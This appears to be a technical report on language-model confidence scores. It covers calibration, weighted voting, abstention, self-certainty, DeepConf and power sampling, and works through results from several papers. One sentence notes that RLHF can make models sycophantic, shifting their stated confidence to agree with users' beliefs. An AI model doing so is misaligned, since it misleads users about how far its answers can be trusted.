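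Temperature scaling keeps the order of the options within one question, but it can change how questions rank by the probability of their top option. Suppose a model gives its first choice 0.64 on one question and splits the rest evenly among three other options. On another question, it gives the four options 0.60, 0.38, 0.01 and 0.01. At a temperature of 2.5, the 0.64 becomes 0.39 and the 0.60 becomes 0.45. The 0.64 falls further because the remaining probability on that question is spread evenly over three options, while on the other question nearly all of it is on one.

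The same thing happens inside a text when the temperature applies to every token. If *p(y)* is the original probability of a text, its new log-likelihood is

$$\frac{1}{T}\log p(y) - \sum_t \log Z_t, \qquad Z_t = \sum_v p(v \mid \text{text before step } t)^{1/T}$$

The first term keeps the original order of the texts. The second depends on all the tokens the model could have written at each step, so it differs from text to text. Suppose two samples, A and B, start with different words, each with probability 0.5. A's second word has probability 0.5, with one alternative, also at 0.5. B's second word has probability 0.56, with eleven alternatives at 0.04 each.

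| Text | Original probability | Square root of the whole | Temperature 2 at each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.13 |

Taking the square root of each sample's whole probability leaves B ahead. Applying a temperature of 2 at each token uses the same exponent, but it lowers the probability of B's second word from 0.56 to 0.25 because the eleven alternatives gain probability. A is now more likely than B. Correcting token probabilities can therefore change which of N samples is the most likely, but the new choice isn't guaranteed to be better. Xie and colleagues use a separate temperature for each token, which could change the order even more. Better calibration on their benchmarks is not evidence about how well the method would choose among long texts.

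Kadavath and colleagues asked models whether their own sampled answers were true, and used the probability of the reply "True", which they called P(True), as the model's confidence. Adding more worked examples to the prompt mainly improved the calibration of P(True). It did less for how well P(True) ranked answers, as measured by AUROC, the chance that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one.

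A method usually needs new information to improve the ranking. Kissling and colleagues got some by asking for the same fact in five wordings and averaging the confidence, counting a wording as zero if it led to a different answer. For Qwen3.5-9B, this reduced the calibration error from 0.114 to 0.034. The Brier score, which depends on ranking as well as calibration, improved from 0.155 to 0.095.

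### Adding scores: the PaLM experiment

When a method adds scores, their size matters as well as their order. Suppose a calibrated score gives three samples with answer A a 20% chance each of being right, and one sample with answer B a 70% chance. The totals are 0.6 and 0.7, so B wins. An overconfident score equal to the square root of each value ranks the four samples in the same order, but the totals are 1.34 and 0.84, so A wins.

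Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, tried adding likelihoods in this way. Self-consistency is their name for majority voting over the final answers of sampled solutions. They used PaLM-540B, a Google base model, gave it worked examples, and drew 40 solutions per question at temperature 0.7. They then compared a plain vote with votes that weighted each solution by its probability. If *wᵢ* is the weight of solution *i* and *n(a)* is the number of solutions that end in answer *a*, the scores are:

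$$\text{sum}(a) = \sum_{i \text{ with answer } a} w_i, \qquad \text{average}(a) = \frac{\text{sum}(a)}{n(a)}$$

The unnormalised weight is the probability of the whole solution. The normalised weight is *e* raised to the average log-probability per token. A majority vote is the sum with every weight set to 1. Here are five invented solutions to a question whose correct answer is 18:

| Solution | Answer | Tokens | Average log-probability | Normalised weight | Unnormalised weight |
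|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 60 | −0.20 | 0.82 | 0.000006 |
| 2 | 18 | 50 | −0.22 | 0.80 | 0.000017 |
| 3 | 18 | 70 | −0.20 | 0.82 | 0.0000008 |
| 4 | 26 | 40 | −0.21 | 0.81 | 0.00022 |
| 5 | 14 | 20 | −0.15 | 0.86 | 0.050 |

The rules then score the three answers as follows:

| Rule | 18 | 26 | 14 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 3 | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| Normalised sum | 2.44 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 18 |
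| Normalised average | 0.813 | 0.811 | 0.861 | 14 |
| Unnormalised sum | 0.00002 | 0.0002 | 0.050 | 14 |
| Unnormalised average | 0.000008 | 0.0002 | 0.050 | 14 |

The accuracy of PaLM-540B under each rule shows the same pattern. MultiArith is another set of arithmetic word problems, and CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge.

| Rule | GSM8K | MultiArith | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 56.5 | 94.7 | 79.0 |
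| Majority vote | 74.4 | 99.3 | 80.7 |
| Normalised sum | 74.1 | 99.3 | 80.7 |
| Normalised average | 22.1 | 59.7 | 52.1 |
| Unnormalised sum | 59.9 | 92.2 | 76.2 |
| Unnormalised average | 56.3 | 90.5 | 74.8 |

Wang and colleagues found that the normalised weights added nothing to the vote because they were nearly equal. PaLM gave all its solutions about the same probability per token, so the normalised sum was almost a count of votes. In a footnote, they conclude that the model was not well calibrated and therefore could not separate correct solutions from wrong ones. In this report's terms, that is a failure of discrimination. Even perfectly calibrated weights would leave the vote unchanged if they all equalled the model's accuracy.

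Near-equal weights can still be informative. If correct solutions reliably had slightly higher weights, a developer could raise every weight to the 50th power so that the small differences decided the vote. In the example, this would make the wrong answer, 14, win because its solution has the highest weight. Weighted voting helps when the weights come from a method that can distinguish good solutions from bad ones, such as the learned score that Fanconi and colleagues used.

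The normalised average does so badly because dividing by the number of votes removes the information about how many solutions agree. It also favours rare answers. Suppose all weights have a mean of 0.81 and a standard deviation of 0.03, whether or not the solution is right. If 25 solutions agree on the correct answer, their average will almost always be between 0.80 and 0.82. If ten wrong answers appear once each, the highest of their weights will typically be about 0.86, so one of them is chosen.

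The unnormalised weights, by contrast, differ too much. In the example, the short solution is about 200 times as probable as the other four together, so adding the weights is nearly the same as picking the most likely solution. That probably explains why the unnormalised sum did only slightly better than greedy decoding on GSM8K and worse on the other two tests.

There is also a statistical reason to leave the weights out. A plain vote count already estimates each answer's total probability, so weighting each sample by its probability counts that probability twice.

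### Comparing scores from different models

*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) gives an example of calibration directly affecting a choice. On practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, 93% of the answers to which GPT-4 assigned an average probability of 0.96 were right, compared with only 55% of the answers to which GPT-3.5 assigned a similar probability.

Suppose a developer asks GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the same question and keeps the more confident answer. If GPT-4's confidence is 0.90 and GPT-3.5's is 0.96, the developer keeps GPT-3.5's answer, which has only about a 55% chance of being correct. Applying the same increasing function to both scores would not help, because GPT-3.5's would still be higher. Calibrating each model separately would help, because it would lower GPT-3.5's score to about 0.55. Similarly, if a single model is more overconfident in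 medicine than in law, calibrating it separately for each field would help in deciding which of its answers a person should check.

### Deciding when to abstain

A system that may say "I don't know" has to compare its confidence with a fixed threshold. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, published in October 2026, tested this with Qwen3-14B. Their scoring rule has a threshold τ. A correct answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong answer loses τ, and abstaining scores 0. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

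$$p(1-\tau) - (1-p)\tau = p - \tau$$

The system should therefore answer only when *p* is above τ. With τ = 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15 and a mistake costs 0.85. A system that reports 0.90 when the true chance is 0.70 will answer, and lose 0.15 on average. (With τ = 0, as in tests that give no points for either a mistake or an abstention, guessing never costs anything.)

The model wrote one greedy answer per question, and Terven and colleagues compared several ways of deciding whether to show it. The simplest used the model's raw P(True) score. Another calibrated that score with a logistic curve fitted on 500 separate questions. For a third, they trained a selector on 8,000 of the model's answers to recognise correct ones, and calibrated its score the same way. The table gives results for 2,000 TriviaQA questions. The last three columns combine thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85.

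| Method | Brier score | AUROC | Questions answered | Answers wrong | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True), uncorrected | 0.314 | 0.779 | 71.0% | 35.7% | −0.075 |
| P(True), calibrated | 0.189 | 0.779 | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 |
| Trained selector, calibrated | 0.154 | 0.852 | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 |
| Always abstaining | – | – | 0% | – | 0 |

Calibration made a harmful system slightly useful, mostly by making it answer fewer questions. It did not change how the system ranked the answers. At a threshold of 0.85, only two of the 2,000 answers had a high enough calibrated P(True) score to be accepted. Both were correct, but two answers are too few to be of much use. The selector was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so at the same threshold it answered 20.9% of the questions and was wrong on 11.3% of those.

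More data for the calibration curve did not close this gap. When Terven and colleagues fitted a curve to the P(True) scores using the selector's 8,000 training examples, the average score stayed at +0.024 because the ranking was still the same. They also tried training Qwen3-14B itself to abstain through reinforcement learning, but the results were inconclusive.

Calibration on one set of questions may not carry over to another. Terven and colleagues applied the curves they had fitted on TriviaQA to 500 questions from NQ-Open, which come from a different source. At the threshold of 0.65, only 37% of the answers accepted using the calibrated P(True) score were right. Averaged over both thresholds, P(True) scored −0.031 and the selector −0.012, so always abstaining would have been better. Automatic marking exaggerated the losses somewhat because it rejected some correct answers with unexpected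 wording. After a partial human review, the selector's result was close to zero.

### Confidence that a model states in words

When developers cannot see token probabilities, they often ask the model how confident it is. *Just Ask for Calibration* reports that GPT-4's stated probabilities were much better calibrated than the model's own probabilities, even after temperature scaling. But better calibration does not make stated confidence better at ranking. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compared stated confidence with confidence from token probabilities in four tuned models that answered multiple-choice questions without extended reasoning. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.68, while confidence from token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80.

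Kumaran then showed each model its answer and let it commit to the answer or abstain. Stated confidence generally predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Token probabilities usually predicted both about equally well.

Stated ranges have similar problems. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked small commercial models rough estimation questions, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, and had them give a range that should contain the answer 99% of the time. On average, the ranges contained the answer about 65% of the time. For GPT-4o-mini, the researchers also built ranges from token probabilities, adding the most probable powers of ten until their combined probability passed 99%. These ranges contained the answer 90% of the time, compared with 64% for the model's stated ranges.

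### Being right and being preferred

All these measurements compare confidence with correctness, not with readers' preferences. If two explanations of a theorem each have a 95% chance of being correct, a perfectly calibrated score will rate them equally, even if every reader finds one clearer. For a poem or a letter of condolence, there may be no correct answer to be confident about. Grouping samples by meaning doesn't solve this, because it ignores differences in wording, which are often why people prefer one sample to another.

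A reward model is calibrated to preferences if outputs win comparisons as often as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts from their rewards. But a developer who keeps the output with the highest reward again uses only the ranking of the rewards, so correcting the predicted win rates would not change the choice.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that RLHF can make models more sycophantic, so that they adjust their confidence to agree with the user's beliefs. People may prefer such an answer even though its stated confidence is a worse guide to whether it is true.

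## Self-certainty: selecting answers by how concentrated the model's predictions are

PaLM gave right and wrong solutions about the same probability per token, so weighting votes by likelihood did not improve on a plain count. But likelihood uses only the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, and at each step the model also computes a probability for every other token in its vocabulary. In *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, Kang, Zhao and Song (2025) proposed a score called self-certainty that uses all of these probabilities. It measures how far the model's predicted distributions are from one in which every token is equally likely.

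### How the score works

For a response of *n* tokens and a vocabulary of *V* tokens, the score is

$$\text{self-certainty} = -\frac{1}{nV}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log\bigl(V\,p_{ij}\bigr)$$

where *p*ᵢⱼ is the probability of vocabulary token *j* at position *i*. If every token had probability 1/*V*, each logarithm would be zero, and so would the score. In any other distribution, the negative logarithms of the tokens below 1/*V* outweigh the positive ones, and the minus sign in front makes the result positive. A higher score therefore means more concentrated predictions.

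Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, with probabilities 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. The score for that position is

$$-\tfrac{1}{3}(\ln 2.70 + \ln 0.15 + \ln 0.15) = -\tfrac{1}{3}(0.993 - 1.897 - 1.897) = 0.93$$

The table compares this with three other distributions, and adds the entropy, which is lower when predictions are more concentrated.

| Probabilities | Self-certainty | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
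| 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0 | 1.10 |
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.01 | 1.09 |
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.39 |
| 0.500, 0.499, 0.001 | 1.67 | 0.70 |

A two-token response with the second distribution at one position and the third at the other would score 0.47, the average of the two. In the last row, the model favors neither of two tokens, yet self-certainty is higher than in the third row because the model gives the remaining token almost no probability. Entropy puts these two rows in the opposite order because it weights each logarithm by the token's probability, while self-certainty weights all tokens equally. In a real vocabulary, nearly all tokens are implausible at any point, so self-certainty mostly reflects how little probability the model gives them.

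The score for a position also doesn't depend on which token the model draws there. If the model draws a token with probability 0.05 from the third distribution, the log-probability is −3.00 instead of the most likely token's −0.11, but self-certainty is 0.93 either way. An unlikely token affects the answer's score only through the predictions that follow it.

Summed log-likelihood falls with every extra token. Self-certainty is an average, so a longer response scores lower only if its extra predictions are less concentrated than the rest. Averaging alone doesn't remove every link with length, though, because a predictable loop raises length-normalised log-likelihood. On one set of mathematics questions, Kang and colleagues found that longer responses tended to score better on perplexity, entropy and other confidence measures, while self-certainty was largely unrelated to length. Responses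 that never reached an answer, often because they repeated themselves, also scored well on perplexity but had low self-certainty. This may be because tokens in a loop have log-probabilities near the maximum of zero, whereas self-certainty has no maximum, so a very predictable token can still score below the response's average.

### Results on mathematics and code

For their main tests, Kang and colleagues sampled Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 64 times per question and left out samples without a readable answer. LiveBench-Math contains questions published after the model's release, and the task in CRUXEval-O is to predict a Python program's output. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

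| Method | LiveBench-Math, N = 32 | GSM8K, N = 64 | MATH, N = 64 | CRUXEval-O, N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 12.2 | 84.0 | 48.0 | 39.9 |
| First readable sample | 17.7 | 82.1 | 49.1 | 42.9 |
| Lowest perplexity | 18.3 | 87.8 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
| Highest self-certainty | 22.0 | 88.9 | 56.7 | 45.8 |
| Majority vote | 26.3 | 91.0 | 63.4 | 50.4 |
| Outcome reward model | – | 89.9 | – | 39.6 |
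| Process reward model | – | 95.2 | – | 48.6 |

Self-certainty beat greedy decoding and perplexity (which ranks samples in the same order as length-normalised log-likelihood) on all four benchmarks. It also benefited more from extra samples. On MATH, its accuracy rose from 54.6% to 56.7% between 8 and 64 samples, while perplexity's fell from 53.3% to 52.0%. Part of the gain over greedy decoding probably comes from skipping unreadable answers, since taking the first readable sample achieves more than half of that gain on LiveBench-Math.

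Majority voting was 2 to 7 points more accurate than self-certainty. The process reward model, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to score each step of a mathematical solution, was the most accurate on GSM8K. The outcome reward model, which scores the response as a whole, was slightly more accurate than self-certainty on GSM8K but no better than greedy decoding on CRUXEval-O. Self-certainty needs no extra model, and it uses probabilities the model already computes while writing its answer.

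The order was the same for a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, in a single trial on medium-difficulty MATH problems. Greedy decoding solved 77.5%, self-certainty with 64 samples 84.1% and majority voting 87.6%.

Self-certainty can also choose among computer programs, where a simple vote doesn't work. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, choosing among 64 programs by self-certainty raised Llama's accuracy from 19.1% with greedy decoding to 21.9%, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct's from 52.1% to 55.4%. Universal self-consistency instead has the model read all the samples and name the most consistent one. With 8 samples, it reached 19.0% for Llama and 54.5% for Qwen, compared with 21.2% and 54.7% for self-certainty. A program is either right or wrong, although Kang and colleagues describe this task as open-ended, so the result doesn't show that self-certainty would pick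 the essay or story that readers like best.

### Combining self-certainty with a vote

Kang and colleagues also used self-certainty to weight votes. They rank the N samples from most to least certain and give the sample with rank *r* the following number of votes for its answer:

$$v(r) = (N - r + 1)^p$$

This method adapts the Borda count, an election method that gives candidates points according to their rank. With *p* = 0, every sample gets one vote, as in majority voting, and with a very large *p*, the method selects the answer from the sample with the highest self-certainty.

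In one of their examples, a shop sells glasses for $5 but charges 60% of that for every second glass. The question is how much 16 glasses cost, and the right answer is $64. Six samples gave three different answers, and the last three columns show the votes for each.

| Answer | Self-certainty of its samples | *p* = 0 | *p* = 1 | *p* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | 17.13 | 1 | 6 | 216 |
| 64 | 16.94, 16.36 | 2 | 9 | 189 |
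| 50 | 16.21, 16.13, 15.87 | 3 | 6 | 36 |

Majority voting picks 50 and the most certain sample gives 12.5, but ranked voting with *p* = 1 picks the right answer. Adding up the scores for each answer would still pick 50, and averaging them would pick 12.5, much as with the likelihood weights in the PaLM experiment. On MATH with 64 samples, averaging was 32.9% accurate, compared with 63.4% for a plain vote.

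Ranked voting improved only a little on the plain vote. With *p* = 1.2, it reached 64.1% on MATH and gained about 0.4 points on average across the four benchmarks and two sample sizes, while *p* = 2 lost about 0.5. The best *p* rises with the number of samples, so a developer needs some questions with known answers to choose it.

### DeepConf: looking at part of a solution

Reasoning models can write tens of thousands of tokens per answer, and an average over all of them can hide a short stretch where the reasoning goes wrong. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, therefore measured confidence over parts of a solution. Their method, DeepConf, starts from a simplified self-certainty that uses only the *k* most probable tokens at each position:

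$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p_{ij}$$

Here too a higher value means more concentrated predictions, because when one token has nearly all the probability, the others in the top *k* have very little. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes this measure from the negative log-probability of the token the model wrote, which has a similar formula.

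DeepConf averages these values over a sliding window of, for example, 2,048 tokens. It can then score a solution by its least confident window, by the average of the lowest 10% of windows, or by the last 2,048 tokens. Suppose a solution of 20,480 tokens has a confidence of 12, except for one stretch of 2,048 tokens where it drops to 6. Its overall average is 11.4, which is higher than that of a second solution with a steady 11. If solutions are scored by their least confident window, the second ranks higher, with 11 against 6.

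Fu and colleagues resampled 512 solutions per problem from a large pool, kept the most confident 10%, and chose the final answer by a vote weighted by confidence. The table gives accuracy on two 2025 mathematics competitions, AIME and HMMT, when solutions are filtered by confidence over their last 2,048 tokens.

| Model and competition | One sample | Majority vote | Vote weighted by average confidence, no filter | Most confident 10% |
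|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME | 76.9 | 82.3 | 82.3 | 87.4 |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT | 58.1 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME | 71.7 | 80.1 | 80.0 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT | 51.9 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 62.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME | 91.8 | 97.0 | 97.1 | 99.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT | 78.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 88.9 |

Weighting by average confidence changed almost nothing, so the gains come from the filter. They are large for DeepSeek-8B and close to zero for Qwen3-32B. GPT-OSS-120B improved on one competition and got worse on the other, and Fu and colleagues attribute the decline to confident wrong answers. Each competition has only 30 problems, so the difference in the best-known result, 99.9% against 97.0%, is less than one problem. Keeping 90% of the solutions is safer but usually changes little.

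A second version saves computation by abandoning solutions early:

1. Write 16 complete solutions and record the least confident window of each.
2. Set a threshold that only the top 10% of these solutions would pass (or the top 90%, in a more cautious setting).
3. Write further solutions, and stop any whose current window falls below the threshold.
4. Finish when one answer has at least 95% of the weighted votes, or after 512 solutions.

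On the four mathematics competitions tested, the 10% setting used 44% to 85% fewer tokens than a majority vote over 512 complete solutions. The largest saving was for GPT-OSS-120B on AIME, where accuracy was 97.9%, compared with 97.1% for the vote. The 99.9% figure comes from the version that writes every solution in full. In a few cases accuracy fell by up to about one percentage point. Some of the saving comes from stopping once the answers agree, which a plain vote could also do without a confidence score.

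### Disrupting the reasoning

If confidence scores pick correct solutions because they respond to sound reasoning, breaking the links between steps should make them much worse at it. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Reasoning or Fluency?*, tested this in January 2026. They drew ten solutions per question from Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-instruct on two mathematics benchmarks and three multiple-choice benchmarks in science and logic. They then chose among the original solutions by self-certainty, average log-likelihood or entropy, but computed these scores under three kinds of disruption:

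- **Attention:** the model scores each step without access to the earlier steps, and in a harsher version without the question either.
- **Parameters:** Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model too small to follow much of the reasoning, computes the scores.
- **Data:** the researchers shuffle the steps, paraphrase each one separately or cut off the end of the solution before scoring it.

Averaging their full results over the three models and five benchmarks gives these accuracies:

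| Score | Undisturbed | Steps shuffled | Scored by the small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 58.6% | 57.3% | 56.2% |
| Average log-likelihood | 57.3% | 56.4% | 55.9% |
| Entropy | 57.0% | 55.5% | 55.9% |

These drops are small, although slightly larger than the average of under 1% that Kim and Kim report. Some individual results fell much further. When the small model computed self-certainty, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AR-LSAT, a set of law-school admission puzzles, fell from 85.7% to 75.2%. Kim and Kim tested paraphrasing only with Qwen3-8B on the MATH-500 problems, where it lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Scoring only the early part of each solution also did little harm.

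The effect of hiding earlier steps is less clear because the paper's table and text are inconsistent. The table shows average losses of 1.8 points for Qwen, 2.3 for Llama and 0.2 for Phi, but the text reports a small gain for Qwen and a loss of 6.9 points for Phi. The table also lists Qwen's GSM8K score as 36%, compared with about 96% in the full results.

Kim and Kim conclude that confidence scores mainly capture local fluency and familiar answer formats, and are largely insensitive to whether one step follows from another. They propose subtracting the part of the score that survives the disruption:

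$$R_{\text{causal}} = R - \alpha \hat{R}$$

The new score is *R* − α*R̂*, where *R* is the ordinary score, *R̂* is the score with the question and earlier steps hidden, and α is usually 0.5. Suppose solution A has *R* = 17.0 and *R̂* = 16.0, while solution B has *R* = 16.8 and *R̂* = 15.0. A has the higher ordinary score, but B has the higher new score, 9.3 to 9.0, because the model's confidence in B depends more on the question and earlier steps.

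They report that the new score raises average accuracy by 0.39 points and responds more to disruption. Their table contradicts both claims. Without disruption, plain self-certainty is more accurate on all five benchmarks, by 0.7 points on average. Shuffling lowers accuracy by 1.3 points with self-certainty and by 1.0 with the new score. Their explanation of the problem may still be right, but these results don't support using the new score to fix it.

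### In defence of confidence scores

A defender of self-certainty could object that Kim and Kim measured sensitivity by which of ten solutions won, not by whether a solution's score fell when they broke it. If shuffling the steps lowers all ten scores by a similar amount, the winner stays the same. A single step can also contain evidence of an error. A wrong sum looks odd even without the steps before it, so a score that ignores the order of steps can still help find valid solutions.

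Small drops also mean little without knowing how much selection had improved accuracy. Qwen3-8B got 97.6% on MATH-500 with self-certainty, so most of the ten solutions to most problems were probably correct, and almost any way of choosing would do well. Kim and Kim give the accuracy of a random choice for one case, Phi on GPQA-Diamond. It was 23.9%, compared with 29.3% for self-certainty and 26.8% for self-certainty after shuffling. Shuffling therefore removed nearly half of the improvement, though the drop was only five answers out of 198.

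A more direct test compares right and wrong answers to the same question. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did this with five reasoning models on AIME and GPQA-Diamond. Averaged over models and benchmarks, a right answer had higher self-certainty than a wrong one 61.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For the log-probability of the top token, the figure was 52.8%. The rest of the distribution therefore contains a little information that the top probability lacks, though the amount varies by model. Qwen3-8B reached 67.2% and GPT-OSS-20B only 52.9%.

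Self-certainty was better at telling easy questions from hard ones. When the model's accuracy differed between two questions, its average self-certainty was higher on the easier one 73.3% of the time. This can make the score look better at selecting answers than it is. A closely related score ranked right answers above wrong ones in about 80% of all pairs, but 99% of those pairs compared answers to different questions. When both answers were to the same question, it ranked the right one higher 58% of the time. Kang and colleagues' plots of correct and incorrect responses also pool many questions, and the same researchers found that self-certainty falls as problems get harder, whether or not the answer is right.

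Zhou and colleagues also found that confidence near the start of a solution hardly separated right from wrong answers to the same question, and that confidence near the end separated them better. This supports DeepConf's use of the last part of a solution. It also suggests that Kim and Kim lost little by cutting off the ends of Qwen's solutions because selection could add little there anyway. When Zhou and colleagues ranked votes by confidence over the last 500 tokens of 256 solutions, accuracy rose from 78.7% to 79.7%, and four of the five models improved. They also used confidence over the first 1,000 tokens to decide how many solutions each question needed. Combining the two methods gave 79.5% accuracy with 82% fewer tokens than the plain vote.

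Some of their results support the critics' view. Digits, mathematical symbols and punctuation had higher confidence than ordinary words in every model, so using more notation can raise a solution's average confidence.

A correct answer can also come with reasoning that readers would not want. Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Reasoning Score*, used GPT-4o-mini to score the reasoning in each model's most confident solution and in a random one. They measured confidence by the average probability of a solution's least probable tokens, not by self-certainty. The most confident solution had better reasoning for four of nine models and worse for five. Phi-4-Reasoning had the largest drop, 13 points on a scale of 100, although 79.3% of its most confident solutions had the right answer. Many of these were a short solution followed by repeated text, which raised their confidence scores.

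## Power sampling: when favouring likely texts improves reasoning

Self-certainty and likelihood best-of-N choose among finished solutions. Power sampling uses likelihood while the model is still writing, to decide which parts of a solution to keep and which to rewrite. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) used it to bring the accuracy of three small models close to what reinforcement learning achieves, without further training or a way to check answers. This result is the strongest recent case for preferring likely texts, although other researchers challenged the explanation for it in October 2026.

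### The power distribution

The power distribution raises the probability of each complete text to a power α above 1, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$\pi_\alpha(y) = \frac{p(y)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^\alpha}$$

With α = 4, the usual choice, a text that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable, but the ranking of texts stays the same. At α = 1, power sampling draws from the model's own distribution. Huang and colleagues' analysis of reinforcement learning with log-likelihood as the reward also leads to the power distribution.

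Lowering the temperature sharpens the choice of each token, which has a different effect. Suppose the first token is A or B, and each can end in two ways:

| Text | Model's probability | Power distribution, α = 2 | Temperature 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first ending | 0.40 | 0.542 | 0.471 |
| A, second ending | 0.10 | 0.034 | 0.029 |
| B, first ending | 0.25 | 0.212 | 0.250 |
| B, second ending | 0.25 | 0.212 | 0.250 |
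| Both texts starting with A | 0.50 | 0.576 | 0.500 |

A and B are equally probable as first tokens, so no temperature can make one more likely than the other. Squaring the probabilities of whole texts favours A because one of its endings is very probable. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a general proof that the two distributions differ, because temperature sampling rescales probabilities at every step while the power distribution rescales them only once.

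Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, show that the two differ by one look-ahead factor per token:

$$\pi_\alpha(\text{next token } v) \propto p(v)^\alpha \times \sum_{\text{completions } c} p(c \mid v)^\alpha$$

In the example, the sum is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 for A and 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 for B, which gives A its share of 0.576.

In the paper's example, a model has to add 2 and 2. It plans with probability 0.4 and otherwise guesses. It is right 95% of the time when it plans and 55% of the time when it guesses, so plain sampling gives the correct answer 71% of the time. Sampling at a temperature of 1/4 makes guessing more common but raises accuracy to 74%. Sampling from the power distribution with α = 4 raises it to 86%.

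The benefit depends on the planned solution being a single likely text. If its probability were split evenly among ten wordings, each would have a probability of only 0.038, and the power distribution would almost never produce any of them. Accuracy would fall to 69%, below that of plain sampling. Splitting probability among wordings causes the same problem in translation.

### How the sampler works

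Nobody can add up the powers of all possible texts, so Karan and Du used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a method from 1953. It needs only the ratio between the probabilities of two texts, and the unknown sum cancels. The sampler works as follows:

1. Write a block of 192 tokens with the model at temperature 1/α, which is 0.25.
2. Pick a random position anywhere in the text so far, and rewrite everything from there to the end of the block at the same temperature.
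3. Replace the old text with the new one with the probability given below. Otherwise, keep the old text.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times.
5. Add another block and go back to step 2, until the text ends or reaches 3,072 tokens.

$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{p(\text{new text})^\alpha}{p(\text{old text})^\alpha} \times \frac{q(\text{old ending})}{q(\text{new ending})}\right)$$

Here *q* is the probability that the model at temperature 0.25 writes that ending. The second ratio corrects for endings that the rewriting step produces too often. If the new text's log-likelihood is 2 higher than the old text's, the first ratio is *e*⁸. If the rewriting step is *e*¹⁰ times as likely to produce the new ending as the old one, the sampler accepts the new text with probability *e*⁻², or about 14%.

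With enough steps, the texts follow the power distribution exactly. But even with ten steps per block, the sampler generates nearly nine times as many tokens as it returns.

### Results against reinforcement learning

Karan and Du compared the sampler with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method that rewards answers an automatic check finds correct. The GRPO models had trained on mathematics problems from MATH. GPQA is a set of 198 hard science questions. The last column gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4-turbo as both judge and opponent. All figures are percentages.

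| Model and method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, temperature 0.25 | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, temperature 0.25 | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 | 5.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 | 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 | 7.6 |
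| Phi-3.5-mini, temperature 0.25 | 47.8 | 58.5 | 29.3 | 18.2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, power sampling | 50.8 | 73.2 | 36.4 | 17.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GRPO | 40.6 | 13.4 | 35.9 | 16.7 |

GRPO scored higher on MATH500 for both Qwen models, and power sampling scored higher on HumanEval for all three models. The widest gap was for Phi on HumanEval, where power sampling scored 73.2% and GRPO scored 13.4%. That gap is weak evidence for power sampling, because GRPO had lowered Phi's score from the 21.3% it got with plain sampling.

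Much of the improvement comes from lowering the temperature. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 49.6% of the MATH500 problems with plain sampling. A lower temperature added 19.4 percentage points, and power sampling added another 5.8.

Power sampling also kept more variety than GRPO. As Karan and Du drew more answers per problem, the share of MATH500 problems with at least one correct answer levelled off early for GRPO but kept rising for power sampling until it matched the base model's.

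Answers from power sampling averaged 679 tokens on MATH500, compared with 600 for plain sampling. This is odd, because a method that favours texts with a high summed log-likelihood should tend to produce shorter answers. It suggests that the sampler does not get close to the power distribution.

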